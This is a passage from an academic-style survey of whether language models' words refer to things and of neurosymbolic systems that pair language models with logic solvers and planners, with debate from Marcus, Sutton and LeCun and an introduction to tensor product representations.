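Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They are unnecessary because text and preference training can meet both conditions. Two systems illustrate why they are insufficient. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that its training sets no clear standard of success beyond matching. SayCan uses a language model to break an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds, so its words refer to no more than they did before it was connected to the robot.

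The SayCan argument is the stronger of the two. A caption such as "a dog in the snow" matches a photograph largely because the photograph shows a dog in the snow. If predicting Othello moves can give a network's states the function of tracking a board, it isn't clear why matching captions to photographs could not give them the function of tracking dogs.

Developers can also connect a language model to a body more closely by training the network that processes language to produce a robot's actions as well, as in models such as RT-2. Training then preserves some internal states because they help the robot succeed, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this plausibly strengthens reference. Harnad similarly thought that an autonomous robot with a language model had a chance of grounding its words, but he disagrees with them about whether a model without a body already has any grounding.

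### Words that keep their reference

People can refer to Napoleon without having met him. The philosopher Saul Kripke (1980) explained this with a chain of use. Somebody gives a person a name, others pick it up, and later speakers refer to that person because of the chain, even if they know little about the person or believe falsehoods about them. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) applies this kind of theory to language models. According to the summary in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026), the paper argues that the strings in a model's input are more than bare strings because they have histories of referring to things, and that a word refers to a thing because of the link between a community's use of the word and the thing, rather than any individual's experiences or ability to recognise the thing. Koch (2025) defends a stronger version of this view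 for proper names and some related terms.

This position requires much less of a model than Coelho Mollo and Millière's does, because it needs no particular internal states or preference training. It suggests that GPT-2's word "bear" referred to bears, and that even Bender and Koller's octopus referred to coconuts when it repeated the islanders' word. Reference of this kind isn't evidence of competence, since the octopus still couldn't build a catapult.

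For most names, the historical part is easy to check, since the training text only has to contain people's uses of the name. But Kripke also required that a speaker who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not refer to the emperor when using it for the pet. Whether language models have intentions is about as contested as whether they understand. A defender of inherited reference must therefore either drop Kripke's requirement or settle that dispute.

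The argument also covers only words with a history of use. When a model writes a formula, it often makes up a predicate, such as QualifiesForSeniorDiscount, that nobody has used before. If the predicate refers to anything, it must do so through the English words it translates, so what it refers to depends on how well the model translated them.

### Referential profiles

Rhee accepts that models inherit reference but finds the account incomplete, because a historical chain does not explain how a model selects the right use of a word in a given sentence. To explain this, Rhee proposes a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences and corrections through which people use an expression to pick something out. The profile of "Paris" includes being the capital of France, the home of the Louvre and the site of the 2015 attacks, and it excludes the town in Texas. No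 speaker uses all of this at once. Two people with very different memories of Paris can still discuss it, because they can correct each other. People judge whether someone refers to Paris by how that person uses the word, since nobody can inspect another person's private link to the city.

Rhee then describes how training could build profiles into a model. The model turns the preceding text into a vector h and gives every token v in its vocabulary a score:

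z_v = h · e_v + b_v

Here e_v is a vector that the model has learned for that token, b_v is a constant, and the product h · e_v is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The model converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The gradient of the training error with respect to each token's score is p(y) − 1 for the token y that came next and p(v) for every other token v. Training moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the score of y and lowers all the others, the most probable ones by the most. After "The Louvre is in", for example, it raises the score of "Paris" and lowers that of "Berlin". Over an enormous number of sentences, these adjustments lead the model to distinguish Paris from Berlin, and Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

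Rhee cites work by Anthropic researchers as evidence that profiles exist inside models. The researchers found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified this pattern, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. Rhee calls such evidence indirect and claims only that models have a "derivative" form of reference, without human perception, memory or understanding.

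The mathematics would be the same if the training text were an encyclopedia of an invented world, whose cities would have equally rich profiles but would not exist. Profiles alone therefore cannot make words refer to things, and the link to the real Paris has to come from the people who wrote about it. Rhee makes this point too, but Harnad could accept every step and still call the meaning borrowed.

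Rhee's account does suggest tests. Researchers can check whether a model distinguishes the two towns named Paris, accepts corrections and recognises the same fact in different words, and whether changing an internal pattern changes these abilities together. Passing would show competence with the word but leave the dispute with Harnad open. Translation mostly requires that competence. For example, choosing between the two readings of "senior" means selecting the right profile from the context.

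### Meaning in the relations between concepts

According to Gubelmann's summary, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a word can have meaning without reference, because meaning lies largely in a concept's role among other concepts. They take language models' performance to suggest that the models have learned such roles. "Unicorn", for example, has a meaning although there are no unicorns. Part of the meaning of "bachelor" is its connection with "unmarried" and "male", and part of the meaning of "larger" is that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C.

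Coelho Mollo and Millière object that relations among words lead only to more words, as in Harnad's dictionary. They make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning arguably consists entirely in the inferences they allow. If a model has learned those inferences, its representation of "and" may be as meaningful as a representation of that word can be. Harnad's treatment of function words suggests the same conclusion. For other words, the objection shows that conceptual roles do not solve Harnad's problem, but Piantadosi and Hill could reply that they were explaining meaning, not reference.

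Their position is fairly easy to check, because a model that has learned the role of "larger" should draw the right conclusions in unfamiliar cases. Merrill and colleagues (2024) reported evidence that models can learn from patterns in text whether one sentence follows from another. But different subjects can share a pattern of relations. The solver in the Andorra example reached the same answer when P replaced Country. For conceptual roles to tie a word to one kind of thing, the relations must be so detailed that only one part of the world fits them.

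### Matching structure across kinds of data

Some evidence suggests that the web may be that rich. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, collect evidence that systems trained independently on text, images, sounds and brain recordings arrange their vectors in similar ways. Training the same system twice from random starting points gives "cat" a vector that points in a different direction each time, but its position relative to "kitten" and "truck" will be much the same. Researchers therefore compare the relations between vectors, for example by measuring how similar every pair of items is within each system and checking whether the two sets of similarities agree.

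In one of the studies they review, Aho and colleagues gave a program vectors for words and images, along with some known word–image pairs. The program had to match two new words with two new images, using only their similarities to the known items. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90 per cent with 83, where guessing would give 50. Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs. In a small test with ten categories, which can be matched in about 3.6 million ways, they reached up to 100 per cent accuracy. A more scalable version correctly classified 51.1 per cent of images from a standard collection, against 10 per cent for guessing.

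Other results are much weaker. A study by He and colleagues compared word similarities in two language systems with the brain responses of people listening to stories, and found average correlations of only about 0.06 and 0.09, which is far from a shared geometry.

The matching experiments weaken Harnad's dictionary argument. A learner with a Chinese dictionary and many unlabelled photographs might work out which words go with which pictures, because the similarities among words follow the similarities among the things in the pictures. But the learner needs the photographs. The researchers in these experiments had both sets of vectors, whereas a text-only model has one. The results suggest that text preserves enough structure to recover much of what words refer to, but they don't show that a model trained only on text has recovered it.

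Ramidi and Scharp reject a bolder interpretation, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the shared structure reflects a fundamental level of reality. They warn that the structure might come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, the way human brains process information, or conditions common to all human data on Earth. People also choose what to photograph, and they tend to photograph things they have words for. One could test how much this matters with recordings from instruments that nobody had pointed at anything in particular. If the match with text disappeared, human choices probably explained much of it.

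### Whether the problem arises at all

Gubelmann distinguishes engineering problems from philosophical ones by asking whether a problem would disappear if theorists changed how they think about the subject. A robot that drops cups has an engineering problem, because it would keep dropping them. But an octopus that had overheard enough experts on fighting bears could give A good advice, so any remaining worry about its lack of grounding would be philosophical.

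Gubelmann traces this worry to the computational theory of mind, particularly Jerry Fodor's version, in which thinking consists of operations on unconscious inner symbols. Because nobody uses those symbols to communicate, it is fair to ask how they get their meaning. Gubelmann defends a pragmatic theory of meaning, in which words in a public language get theirs from a community's norms for using them correctly. "This is a dog" has a meaning because such norms exist for it, while "tkr br drkg" has no norms and so no meaning. On this theory, no separate link between word and thing is necessary. The norms leave patterns in text, from which a language model might infer them, though Floridi and colleagues would still deny that the model takes part in the community's practice.

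As evidence for the pragmatic theory, Gubelmann points out that language models have succeeded at many linguistic tasks that people had thought beyond them. These successes count against Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus would fail. But Coelho Mollo and Millière would expect them too, so they give little reason to prefer the pragmatic theory to theirs.

Gubelmann argues that the vectors inside a model are not symbols, so there is nothing to ground unless researchers have a reason to suppose that models contain something like Fodor's inner symbols. Fodor inferred such symbols in people because they can form endlessly many new sentences ("Mary's daughter's daughter's ...") and their thoughts are systematically connected, as in deductive reasoning. In 2024 Gubelmann found no solid evidence of either ability in language models, but allowed that decisive reasons to suppose they have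 inner symbols would mean reconsidering the argument. Models have since become much better at long deductions, which weakens the premise that such evidence is lacking, although a network might reason systematically without inner symbols. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern is perhaps a better candidate for an inner symbol, since researchers can identify it, and changing it changes what the model writes.

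Even if Gubelmann is right about the network, the argument does not extend to a solver. A solver manipulates symbols by their form alone, and Gubelmann thinks the grounding problem makes sense for systems that do this.

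## The case that symbolic AI returns with a language model as translator

A solver is useful once someone gives it the right formulas, whatever its symbols mean. When MYCIN and Cyc were built, trained people had to write these formulas by hand. Advocates of a return to symbolic AI argue that a language model can now do most of this work. A user describes a problem in English, the model translates it into a formal representation, and a solver works out the answer. Researchers use the term "neurosymbolic" for any system that combines a neural network with a symbolic program.

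The argument requires that the model translate well enough and that the solver reason better than the model would on its own. It doesn't depend on whether the model's words refer to anything. Harnad could accept the argument, since he saw no need for intrinsic meaning in a machine that people want only for its performance.

### Stating the problem

In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on solvers and language models, Szeider (2026) recalls a promise that Eugene Freuder made in 1997 for one branch of symbolic AI: the user states the problem and the computer solves it. Computers now do the solving rather well, and programs that search for true-or-false values to satisfy a formula routinely handle millions of variables. Users have had more trouble stating the problem. Most people can describe a fair timetable in words, but few can write the constraints that define "fair". If an expert has to write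 them, the user must go back to the expert after every change of mind.

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, give three reasons why AI based on logic stalled, and language models help with some more than others. One reason is that almost no application has all its relevant knowledge written down. Language models help here because they are trained on so much of what people have written. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe language models as replacing the "knowledge engineer", the person who used to get rules from specialists, provided we relax the requirement that the knowledge be correct.

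Another reason is that most rules have exceptions, while a formula such as ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)) allows none. A language model can write that formula faster than a person can, but the formula is still false because penguins are birds that don't fly. Belle and Marcus's remaining reason is that logic is poorly suited to the large amounts of data from cameras and microphones, and translating sentences into logic doesn't solve that problem. The case for a return is therefore strongest for problems that people can already state in words.

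### From sentence to answer

In *Logic-LM* (2023), Pan, Albalak and colleagues built an early version of what became the standard pipeline. One of their test problems concerns Karen, who binge-watches every popular Netflix show. She downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. She does not download the Netflix show *Black Mirror*. Is *Black Mirror* popular?

**Translate.** The prompt describes the grammar of the formal language and gives a few sentences paired with their formulas. GPT-4 then chose predicates for the Karen problem and wrote, among other lines:

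- ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x))
- ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))
- NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror)
- Question: Popular(blackMirror)?

The sign ↔ means "if and only if".

The pipeline passes the formulas to Prover9, a first-order logic solver that looks for contradictions, as in the Andorra example. *Black Mirror* is a Netflix show that Karen doesn't download, so by the formula with ↔ she doesn't binge-watch it. She would binge-watch it if it were popular, so it isn't popular.

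When a formula has a syntax error, the solver returns an error message instead of an answer. For one problem, GPT-4 wrote Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9, in which no quantifier binds y. The pipeline sends the faulty formula back to the model with the error message and examples of common mistakes and their corrections. This repeats until the formula runs or the model runs out of attempts.

The system also has to put the solver's result into words. A fixed rule is enough to report "false", but if the solver returns {convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3}, a language model has to turn that into "the convertible is the oldest".

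GPT-4's formula with ↔ isn't quite faithful, because it implies that Karen downloads nothing except Netflix shows, which is not in the original text. The proof about *Black Mirror* never uses this implication, so the answer is still right. But the repair step could not have caught the mistake, because the formula is grammatical and the solver returns no error.

Pan and colleagues' measurements support this. On FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems in natural English, repair raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy among those that ran went from 80.4 to 79.9 per cent. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a separate judge of whether a formula is correct, which their system lacked.

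### What the solver added in 2023

Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, used voting instead of repair. Their system has the model translate each problem ten times, runs Prover9 on each translation, discards those with errors and takes the most common answer. They also tested a version without the solver, in which the model wrote the formulas and then judged the conclusion itself, and it did about as well as having the model answer directly. Writing the problem in logic didn't help the models of 2023 to reason, so the gains from the full system came from Prover9. This result supports the advocates more directly than any other early result.

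The size of the gain depended on the kind of problem. On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated puzzles with short sentences, GPT-4 with LINC got 98.3 per cent right, far more than with chain of thought, in which it writes out its reasoning in English. On FOLIO it got 72.5 per cent, against 75.3 for chain of thought, a difference that could easily be chance. Logic-LM helped GPT-4 on FOLIO (78.9 per cent against 70.6) but did worse than chain of thought on PrOntoQA, another computer-generated set (83.2 against 98.8). Pan and colleagues write that Logic-LM wins on every dataset, but their own results contradict this. Their better-supported finding is that the solver's advantage grows with the length of the deduction, from about 7 per cent on problems that need no intermediate steps to 39 per cent on the deepest.

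Problems written in natural English brought back an old difficulty, the missing common sense that McCarthy had described. One FOLIO problem states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. The model translated the general rule with the conditions Person(x) and Book(y), then wrote only Reads(Harry, Walden). Prover9 could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula stated that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. The model surely had these facts in some form but didn't write them down.

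Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, applied the same idea to planning. When they asked GPT-4 to rearrange a tower of five blocks, it put block 3 on block 5 and two moves later tried to put block 2 on block 5 as well, which had no room for it. In LLM+P, the model writes only the PDDL problem file, which gives the starting position and the goal. A standard planner, Fast Downward, finds the moves, and the model translates them into English. On twenty block-stacking problems, the system found a shortest plan for 90 per cent, against 15 per cent for GPT-4 alone (30 per cent counting longer plans that work). It solved none of the problems in a task about painting floor tiles, mostly because the model's files left out starting conditions, such as which tiles adjoin.

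LLM+P still needed a human expert to write the domain file, which contains the rules for each action, and an example problem with its correct translation. Without the example, the system solved no problems in any of seven domains. A domain file for blocks is short, and one file serves every problem in the domain, but in Cyc's terms it is the part that holds the knowledge. LLM+P therefore automated the translation of particular problems, while people still wrote the general rules. Kambhampati and colleagues propose having a model draft the domain file too, with experts correcting the draft once per domain.

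Companies have sold the same arrangement. Elemental Cognition calls its product an "LLM sandwich", in which a language model turns documents and experts' rules into formal knowledge, a reasoning engine solves the problem, and a language model explains the result. The company lists round-the-world travel planning and investment analysis among its uses, and promises provably correct answers. Such a proof can show that an answer follows from the rules, but not that the rules are correct. Elemental Cognition's more interesting idea may be its intermediate language, Cogent, which reads like English but runs as code. This lets a person read the translation before the solver uses it, a step most pipelines lack.

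### Choosing a solver, and leaving some clauses in English

In the 2023 systems, researchers decided in advance which solver would handle which set of problems. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) let the language model choose the solver. The model splits the input into separate questions, labels each with a type of reasoning, and sends each one to one of four programs: Pyke for chains of if-then rules, Prover9 for first-order logic, MiniZinc for arranging things under constraints, and Z3 for formulas that mix logic with arithmetic and other data. GPT-4o chose the expected program 98 per cent of the time. On a mixture of five datasets, the whole system scored 92.1 per cent, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 75.1 per cent, even when given the label as a hint.

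The comparison has weak spots. DeepSeek-V3.1 answering directly got 7.8 per cent of the PrOntoQA questions right, although random guessing on these true-or-false questions would get about 50 per cent. Something other than poor reasoning must have gone wrong, so the gap for that model is hard to interpret. On FOLIO, GPT-4o with the solver (69.1 per cent) did worse than GPT-4o with only the hint (76.0), as in 2023. Small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly chose the right solver but could not write its language, and scored between 8 and 26 per cent on the mixture until the researchers trained them on GPT-4o's translations.

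All these designs need every relevant part of a problem in formal terms. Most documents resist that. Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, take a content-moderation policy as their example. A message counts as disruptive if it addresses a group (C1), if a trait such as ethnicity, gender or nationality defines that group (C2), and if the message shows bias (C3), relates to violence (C4) or relates to genocide (C5). No formula captures "bias", but the connections between the clauses are plain logic:

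d = C1 ∧ C2 ∧ (C3 ∨ C4 ∨ C5)

Logitext is a language that leaves each clause in English and formalizes only the logical connections between clauses. To classify a message, the language model judges whether each clause holds, and the Z3 solver combines the results. Suppose a moderator instead wants a test message that is disruptive but involves neither violence nor genocide. Z3 sets the clauses for violence and genocide, C4 and C5, to false and finds that C1, C2 and C3 must then all be true. The model drafts a message, checks it against each clause and revises whatever fails. If it cannot produce a suitable message, the program excludes that combination of values and Z3 finds another.

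The moderator could ask for one message for each valid combination. The formula allows seven, since C1 and C2 must be true and at least one of the other three must be. Oh and colleagues tested longer policies, with 6 to 21 or more clauses, and found that GPT-5 on its own missed over 99 per cent of the combinations that Z3 could list. Part of the gap is probably due to length, because a long policy can allow more combinations than anybody would write out. On simple classification, the advantage of using Z3 shrank as models improved. Logitext also gives a weaker guarantee than Logic-LM does, because Z3 guarantees only the logic between the clauses, and the model still judges whether a message shows bias.

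### A generator with an outside checker

Kambhampati and colleagues think language models should do more than translate. In their design, LLM-Modulo, the model guesses a whole plan and other programs criticise it. Some critics are strict, such as VAL, which checks a plan against a PDDL domain file. Others judge style and may be language models. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again until the plan passes every strict critic. People help write the domain file and complete the user's request, but they stay out of the loop because they might unintentionally guide the model to the right answer. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, succeeded this way by reading its questioner's reactions.

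They prefer checkers to solvers because a solver accepts only problems that fit its language, while a plan for a space mission has to satisfy many specialists, each of whom can say at most that they have no objection. The drawback is that the system may never find a plan, though any plan it returns has passed the checks. They also concede that a standard planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle.

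With VAL as critic, GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of blocks problems within 15 rounds. When the researchers replaced the names of blocks and actions with misleading ones, it solved only about 10 per cent. The change would not have affected a planner, but GPT-4, unlike VAL, relies on what the words suggest.

"LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks" bases its claim that language models can't plan on tests of models from 2023 and 2024. It reports that about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans worked, but that Claude 3 Opus solved 59 per cent of the blocks problems in one setting. The proposed design, in which a language model suggests plans and critics check them, doesn't depend on that claim, since a better model would pass the checks sooner.

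Guessing and checking can also help with another weakness of symbolic AI, which is that it can be slow. Szeider describes a system in which a language model suggests extra constraints to narrow a solver's search. The system tries each suggestion on about 15 small examples, keeps the best three and runs them alongside the original problem, so a bad guess does little harm. One test problem was to schedule golfers into weekly groups so that no two play together twice. The model proposed fixing everyone's group in the second week, and the solver then took three minutes on instances it had not finished in ten hours. Renaming the golfers as zoo animals did not make the suggestions worse, but replacing the names with abstract symbols did.

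### A model that calls tools, and the case of Claude Code

In the designs above, a fixed program decides when to call the model and when to run the solver, whereas in an agent the model decides when to call a tool. Asked for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, Szeider's agent wrote a MiniZinc model piece by piece, while a program rejected any invalid piece. It then called the solver and reported a route of 1,564 kilometres that the solver had proved shortest. Szeider's later agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes and runs Python until its solution works. It solved all 101 problems in a benchmark where the best fixed workflow had reached about 70 per cent. Szeider had first clarified 31 ambiguous problems and corrected 19 reference solutions, so some of the gap may come from these changes.

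Gary Marcus has argued for combining neural networks with symbolic AI for 25 years. He and Belle call this a promising way, perhaps the only way, to overcome the limits of neural networks. Scientific American has reported the doubts of opponents such as Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. Belle and Marcus count DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof as successes, but say neurosymbolic methods are probably necessary for reliable AI, not sufficient.

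Marcus's boldest example is Claude Code, Anthropic's program in which a language model writes and edits software. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written after the program's source code leaked, he pointed to the 3,167 lines that he calls its kernel. The kernel is largely one IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 deep, and it runs the same way every time. He argues that McCarthy, Minsky and Simon would have recognised it at once, and that Claude Code owes its quality to combining a language model with this kind of symbolic code, not to scaling.

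Readers objected that this is ordinary software. Every commercial chatbot runs inside hand-written code, and one commenter noted that OpenAI was already screening GPT-3's output with simple text matching. By that standard, a login page that checks passwords would make a chatbot neurosymbolic. Marcus argues in the post that classical symbolic AI was made of just such rules, and that calling code means using symbolic AI for an important part of the work. He admits that the symbolic part of Claude Code is a mess, and calls neurosymbolic AI only a starting point.

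Marcus is right about the history, since MYCIN consisted largely of if-then rules. But MYCIN's rules were about bacteria and drugs, and the program reached its advice by drawing conclusions from them. The number of branches in a control program doesn't show whether any of them draws a conclusion about the user's problem. The leak doesn't support the claim about quality either, which would require comparing the same model with and without those rules. Szeider's tests come closer to such a comparison. His agent did no better with 800 lines of detailed instructions than with fewer than 50, while changing the model lowered the success rate on ten problems from 100 per cent to between 80 and 87 per cent. Running code and reading the result seems to have been what helped. That supports Marcus's remark about calling code, but it gives little support to his argument about the 486 branches.

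### What would count as a return

Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" and leave open, in a footnote, whether connecting a Python interpreter counts in the same way as connecting a solver. This makes the claim that symbolic AI has returned nearly unfalsifiable. Newell and Simon's definition of a physical symbol system already fits nearly any general-purpose computer, and every language model runs on one.

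Mättas, Järv and Tammet use a narrower test in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work up to mid-2026. A system must have explicit symbols with defined operations, such as formulas, plans or executable programs, and those operations must constrain, check or otherwise take part in its training or reasoning. Merely calling a tool or retrieving a document doesn't qualify. Logic-LM, LINC, LLM+P and Logitext all pass. Claude Code arguably passes too when the model writes a program and the computer runs it, but not because of the kernel that impressed Marcus.

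Kambhampati and colleagues apply a stricter standard, calling the neurosymbolic label an "undeserved badge" for pipelines that run one way, from translator to solver. By that standard, LINC and LLM+P would not qualify, and Logic-LM would qualify only because it sends the solver's error messages back to the language model. This seems too strict if the question is whether symbolic AI has returned, because in LLM+P the planner does all the planning.

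One can test whether the symbolic part contributes anything by removing it. Olausson and colleagues did this by having the model judge its own formulas, and accuracy fell. The test also separates cases that the survey's definition groups together. Yang and colleagues describe LoGiPT, a project that teaches language models to imitate a logic solver by training them on its reasoning steps. Mättas and colleagues would count a solver that takes part in training, but the trained model runs without one, so there is no solver to remove.

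The argument began with the labour of writing knowledge by hand, so what people still write matters too. People wrote a domain file and an example for LLM+P, and a page of instructions for Szeider's agent. Building a control program of 3,167 lines is closer to how people built expert systems, even if a model wrote some of the lines.

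## The case against separate symbolic parts

A solver that improves a system's results today can still be a poor foundation if larger neural networks will soon do as well without it. Opponents of neurosymbolic AI have reason to expect this because hand-built knowledge has repeatedly lost to general methods that use more computing power. Another reason is that, according to recent research on the insides of neural networks, trained networks seem to develop something like symbols without engineers building them in.

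### The bitter lesson

The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton argues that computing gets cheaper so quickly that, over any period much longer than a typical research project, methods that can use more of it overtake methods that depend on researchers' knowledge of a subject. Researchers could in theory pursue both, but in practice time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and built-in knowledge tends to make a system harder to scale.

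The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves also surpassed Go programs built on human knowledge. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once programmed systems to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learned their own features later did much better.

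Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods for finding things out, and that search and learning are the two that seem to scale without limit. He also says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so he would expect a solver to raise scores this year, and only a record over many years could count against him. In 2025 he applied the lesson to neurosymbolic AI, saying in a Nature article that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

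Sutton's 2019 essay contains little argument against symbols themselves, though. The article presents it as a history of symbolic methods losing to data and computation, but the 1997 chess program searched through positions according to exact rules and relied little on learning. Sutton counts Go as a victory for search and learning, while the article cites DeepMind's AlphaGo as a neurosymbolic system, in which a neural network picks out promising moves for a symbolic search to examine. The chess program and AlphaGo both contained the rules of their games. This did no harm because people invented those rules and can state them completely, which nobody can do for birds or illnesses. Sutton's warning concerns the outside world, whose complexity he calls endless, so it counts heavily against Cyc and much less against a solver that checks a timetable.

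Advocates also argue that symbolic parts reduce the amount of training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher quoted in the article, uses a neural network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they relate. She says that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy on this task, while hers needs 70,000 and still reaches 92 per cent with 7,000. Sutton could accept these figures, which matter most where examples are expensive to collect, as they often are in robotics.

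### When the model writes the formulas

One possible reply to Sutton's remark concerns the word "manually". In a pipeline such as Logic-LM, a language model writes the formulas about Karen and Netflix, not a person, and later models write them better because developers train them with more data and computation. Prover9 contains no facts about television and only searches for contradictions. In Sutton's terms, such a system consists of learning and search.

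Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, tested a version of this reply. In an older kind of neurosymbolic system, engineers train a small neural network to turn an image or a text into symbols, and a hand-written program computes the answer. The network never sees the correct symbols and learns only from whether the program's final answer is correct. Stein and colleagues replaced the small network with a foundation model, a large model trained on general data, and simply prompted it for the symbols.

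The prompted models beat the specially trained networks by 39 percentage points at working out family relationships from a text and by 15 at answering questions about pictures of objects. They did worse by 11 points at adding handwritten digits, 25 at evaluating handwritten arithmetic and 31 at naming a plant from a photograph of its leaf, though the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

Stein and colleagues then looked at how the trained networks had outperformed the prompted large model. For leaves, the hand-written program is a decision tree that uses the leaf's edge, shape and texture. On photographs that the trained network got right and the prompted model got wrong, most of the people the researchers asked disagreed with the trained network about the edge and the shape. The network had learned to output whatever labels led the tree to the right plant. In one family puzzle, the network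 wrongly labeled Benjamin as Timothy's son, and the program reached the right answer because of that error. The comparison is a little unfair to the trained networks, since it covers only cases where the prompted model had failed, and many of those images are ambiguous.

Stein and colleagues concede a good deal to Sutton. They want large general models in place of specially trained parts, and they treat the hand-written program as a source of error. But they still think a program should do the reasoning, and they say the main unsolved problem is getting the model to choose the symbols and the program by itself. Szeider's agent, which writes its own Python, already does some of this.

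Sutton doesn't regard language models as the general method. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Anyone who uses the bitter lesson to argue against solvers therefore has to explain why it doesn't also apply to the language model that does the translating. Sutton made a partial exception for mathematics, where a system can have a real goal, such as finding a proof. He objects to learning from text because nothing in it defines a right answer. A solver or a proof assistant does define one, at least for the formal problem, so a separate symbolic part could supply some of the feedback he finds missing.

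### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more technical objection in a clip from the *Yann LeCun* episode of AI Podcast. He said that logic-based models of reasoning are discrete and so "incompatible with gradient-based learning". Browning and LeCun develop the point in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*.

Training changes a network's internal numbers in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error, but a formula can't change slightly. In the example of the Swedes, there is nothing halfway between ∃x ∀y and ∀y ∃x. When the network's numbers change a little, the formula it writes usually stays the same, and so does the solver's answer, until at some point both change abruptly. The error signal therefore stops at the solver and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the network's numbers.

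"Incompatible" overstates a real difficulty. Pipelines like Logic-LM avoid it because developers train the language model beforehand, so no gradients have to pass back through the solver. Scallop, one of the older systems that Stein and colleagues tested, does train a network through a program, which it puts in a form that gradients can pass through. Developers can also train a model using only a verdict on its output, as they do when judges rank its answers. But a verdict on the final answer doesn't show which symbol was wrong, and the leaf experiment shows what a network can learn from such a signal.

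Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes LeCun's proposed system of six modules, all differentiable. Browning and LeCun argue that a hard-coded symbolic module would force all of a system's reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck. They don't reject hybrid systems outright, since "people should go with what works", but they note that researchers have worked on them since the 1980s without finding a complete solution.

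Browning and LeCun disagree with Marcus about whether engineers must build in the manipulation of symbols or a network can learn it. When people asked the image generator DALL-E for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle, or a squirrel wearing the harness. Marcus takes such errors as evidence that the system doesn't grasp the structure of the sentence, while Browning and LeCun expect further training to reduce them. When the system draws a pink beagle, it fails to keep track of which property belongs to which object, and researchers can look inside a network to see whether it represents such pairings.

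### Tensor product representations

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments that test whether ordinary networks keep track of pairings using the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1987. In this scheme, each item (a "filler") has a vector, and so does each position or function that an item can have (a "role"). Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

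Take the list Q, M. Let Q be (1, 2) and M be (3, 1), and let the roles be (1, 1) for "first" and (1, −1) for "second". Then:

- Q as first gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2).
- M as second gives a grid with rows (3, −3) and (1, −1).
- Their sum has rows (4, −2) and (3, 1).

Every number in the sum mixes both letters, but one can still get either letter back. Multiplying each row by (1, 1), number by number, and adding gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Halving these gives (1, 2), which is Q, the first item. The list M, Q has a different sum, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). Without the roles, adding the two letters' vectors gives (4, 3) in either order.

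A network's own vectors may be longer or shorter than such a grid, and may hold the same information in a rotated or stretched form. The equation for a network's vector E therefore allows for this:

E ≈ W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here f_i and r_i are the vectors for the i-th filler and its role, and ⊗ binds them. W is a matrix that transforms the sum, and b is a constant vector.

### How DISCOVER fits the equation

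DISCOVER tests whether such an equation describes a given network. The simplest experiment used networks that reverse lists of up to six letters.

1. The researchers train the network. One half, the encoder, turns the list into a vector, and the other half, the decoder, produces the reversed list from that vector.
2. They guess what roles the network might use. A letter's role might be its position from the left, its position from the right, both together ("bidirectional"), or its two neighbours. As a control, all letters can have the same role.
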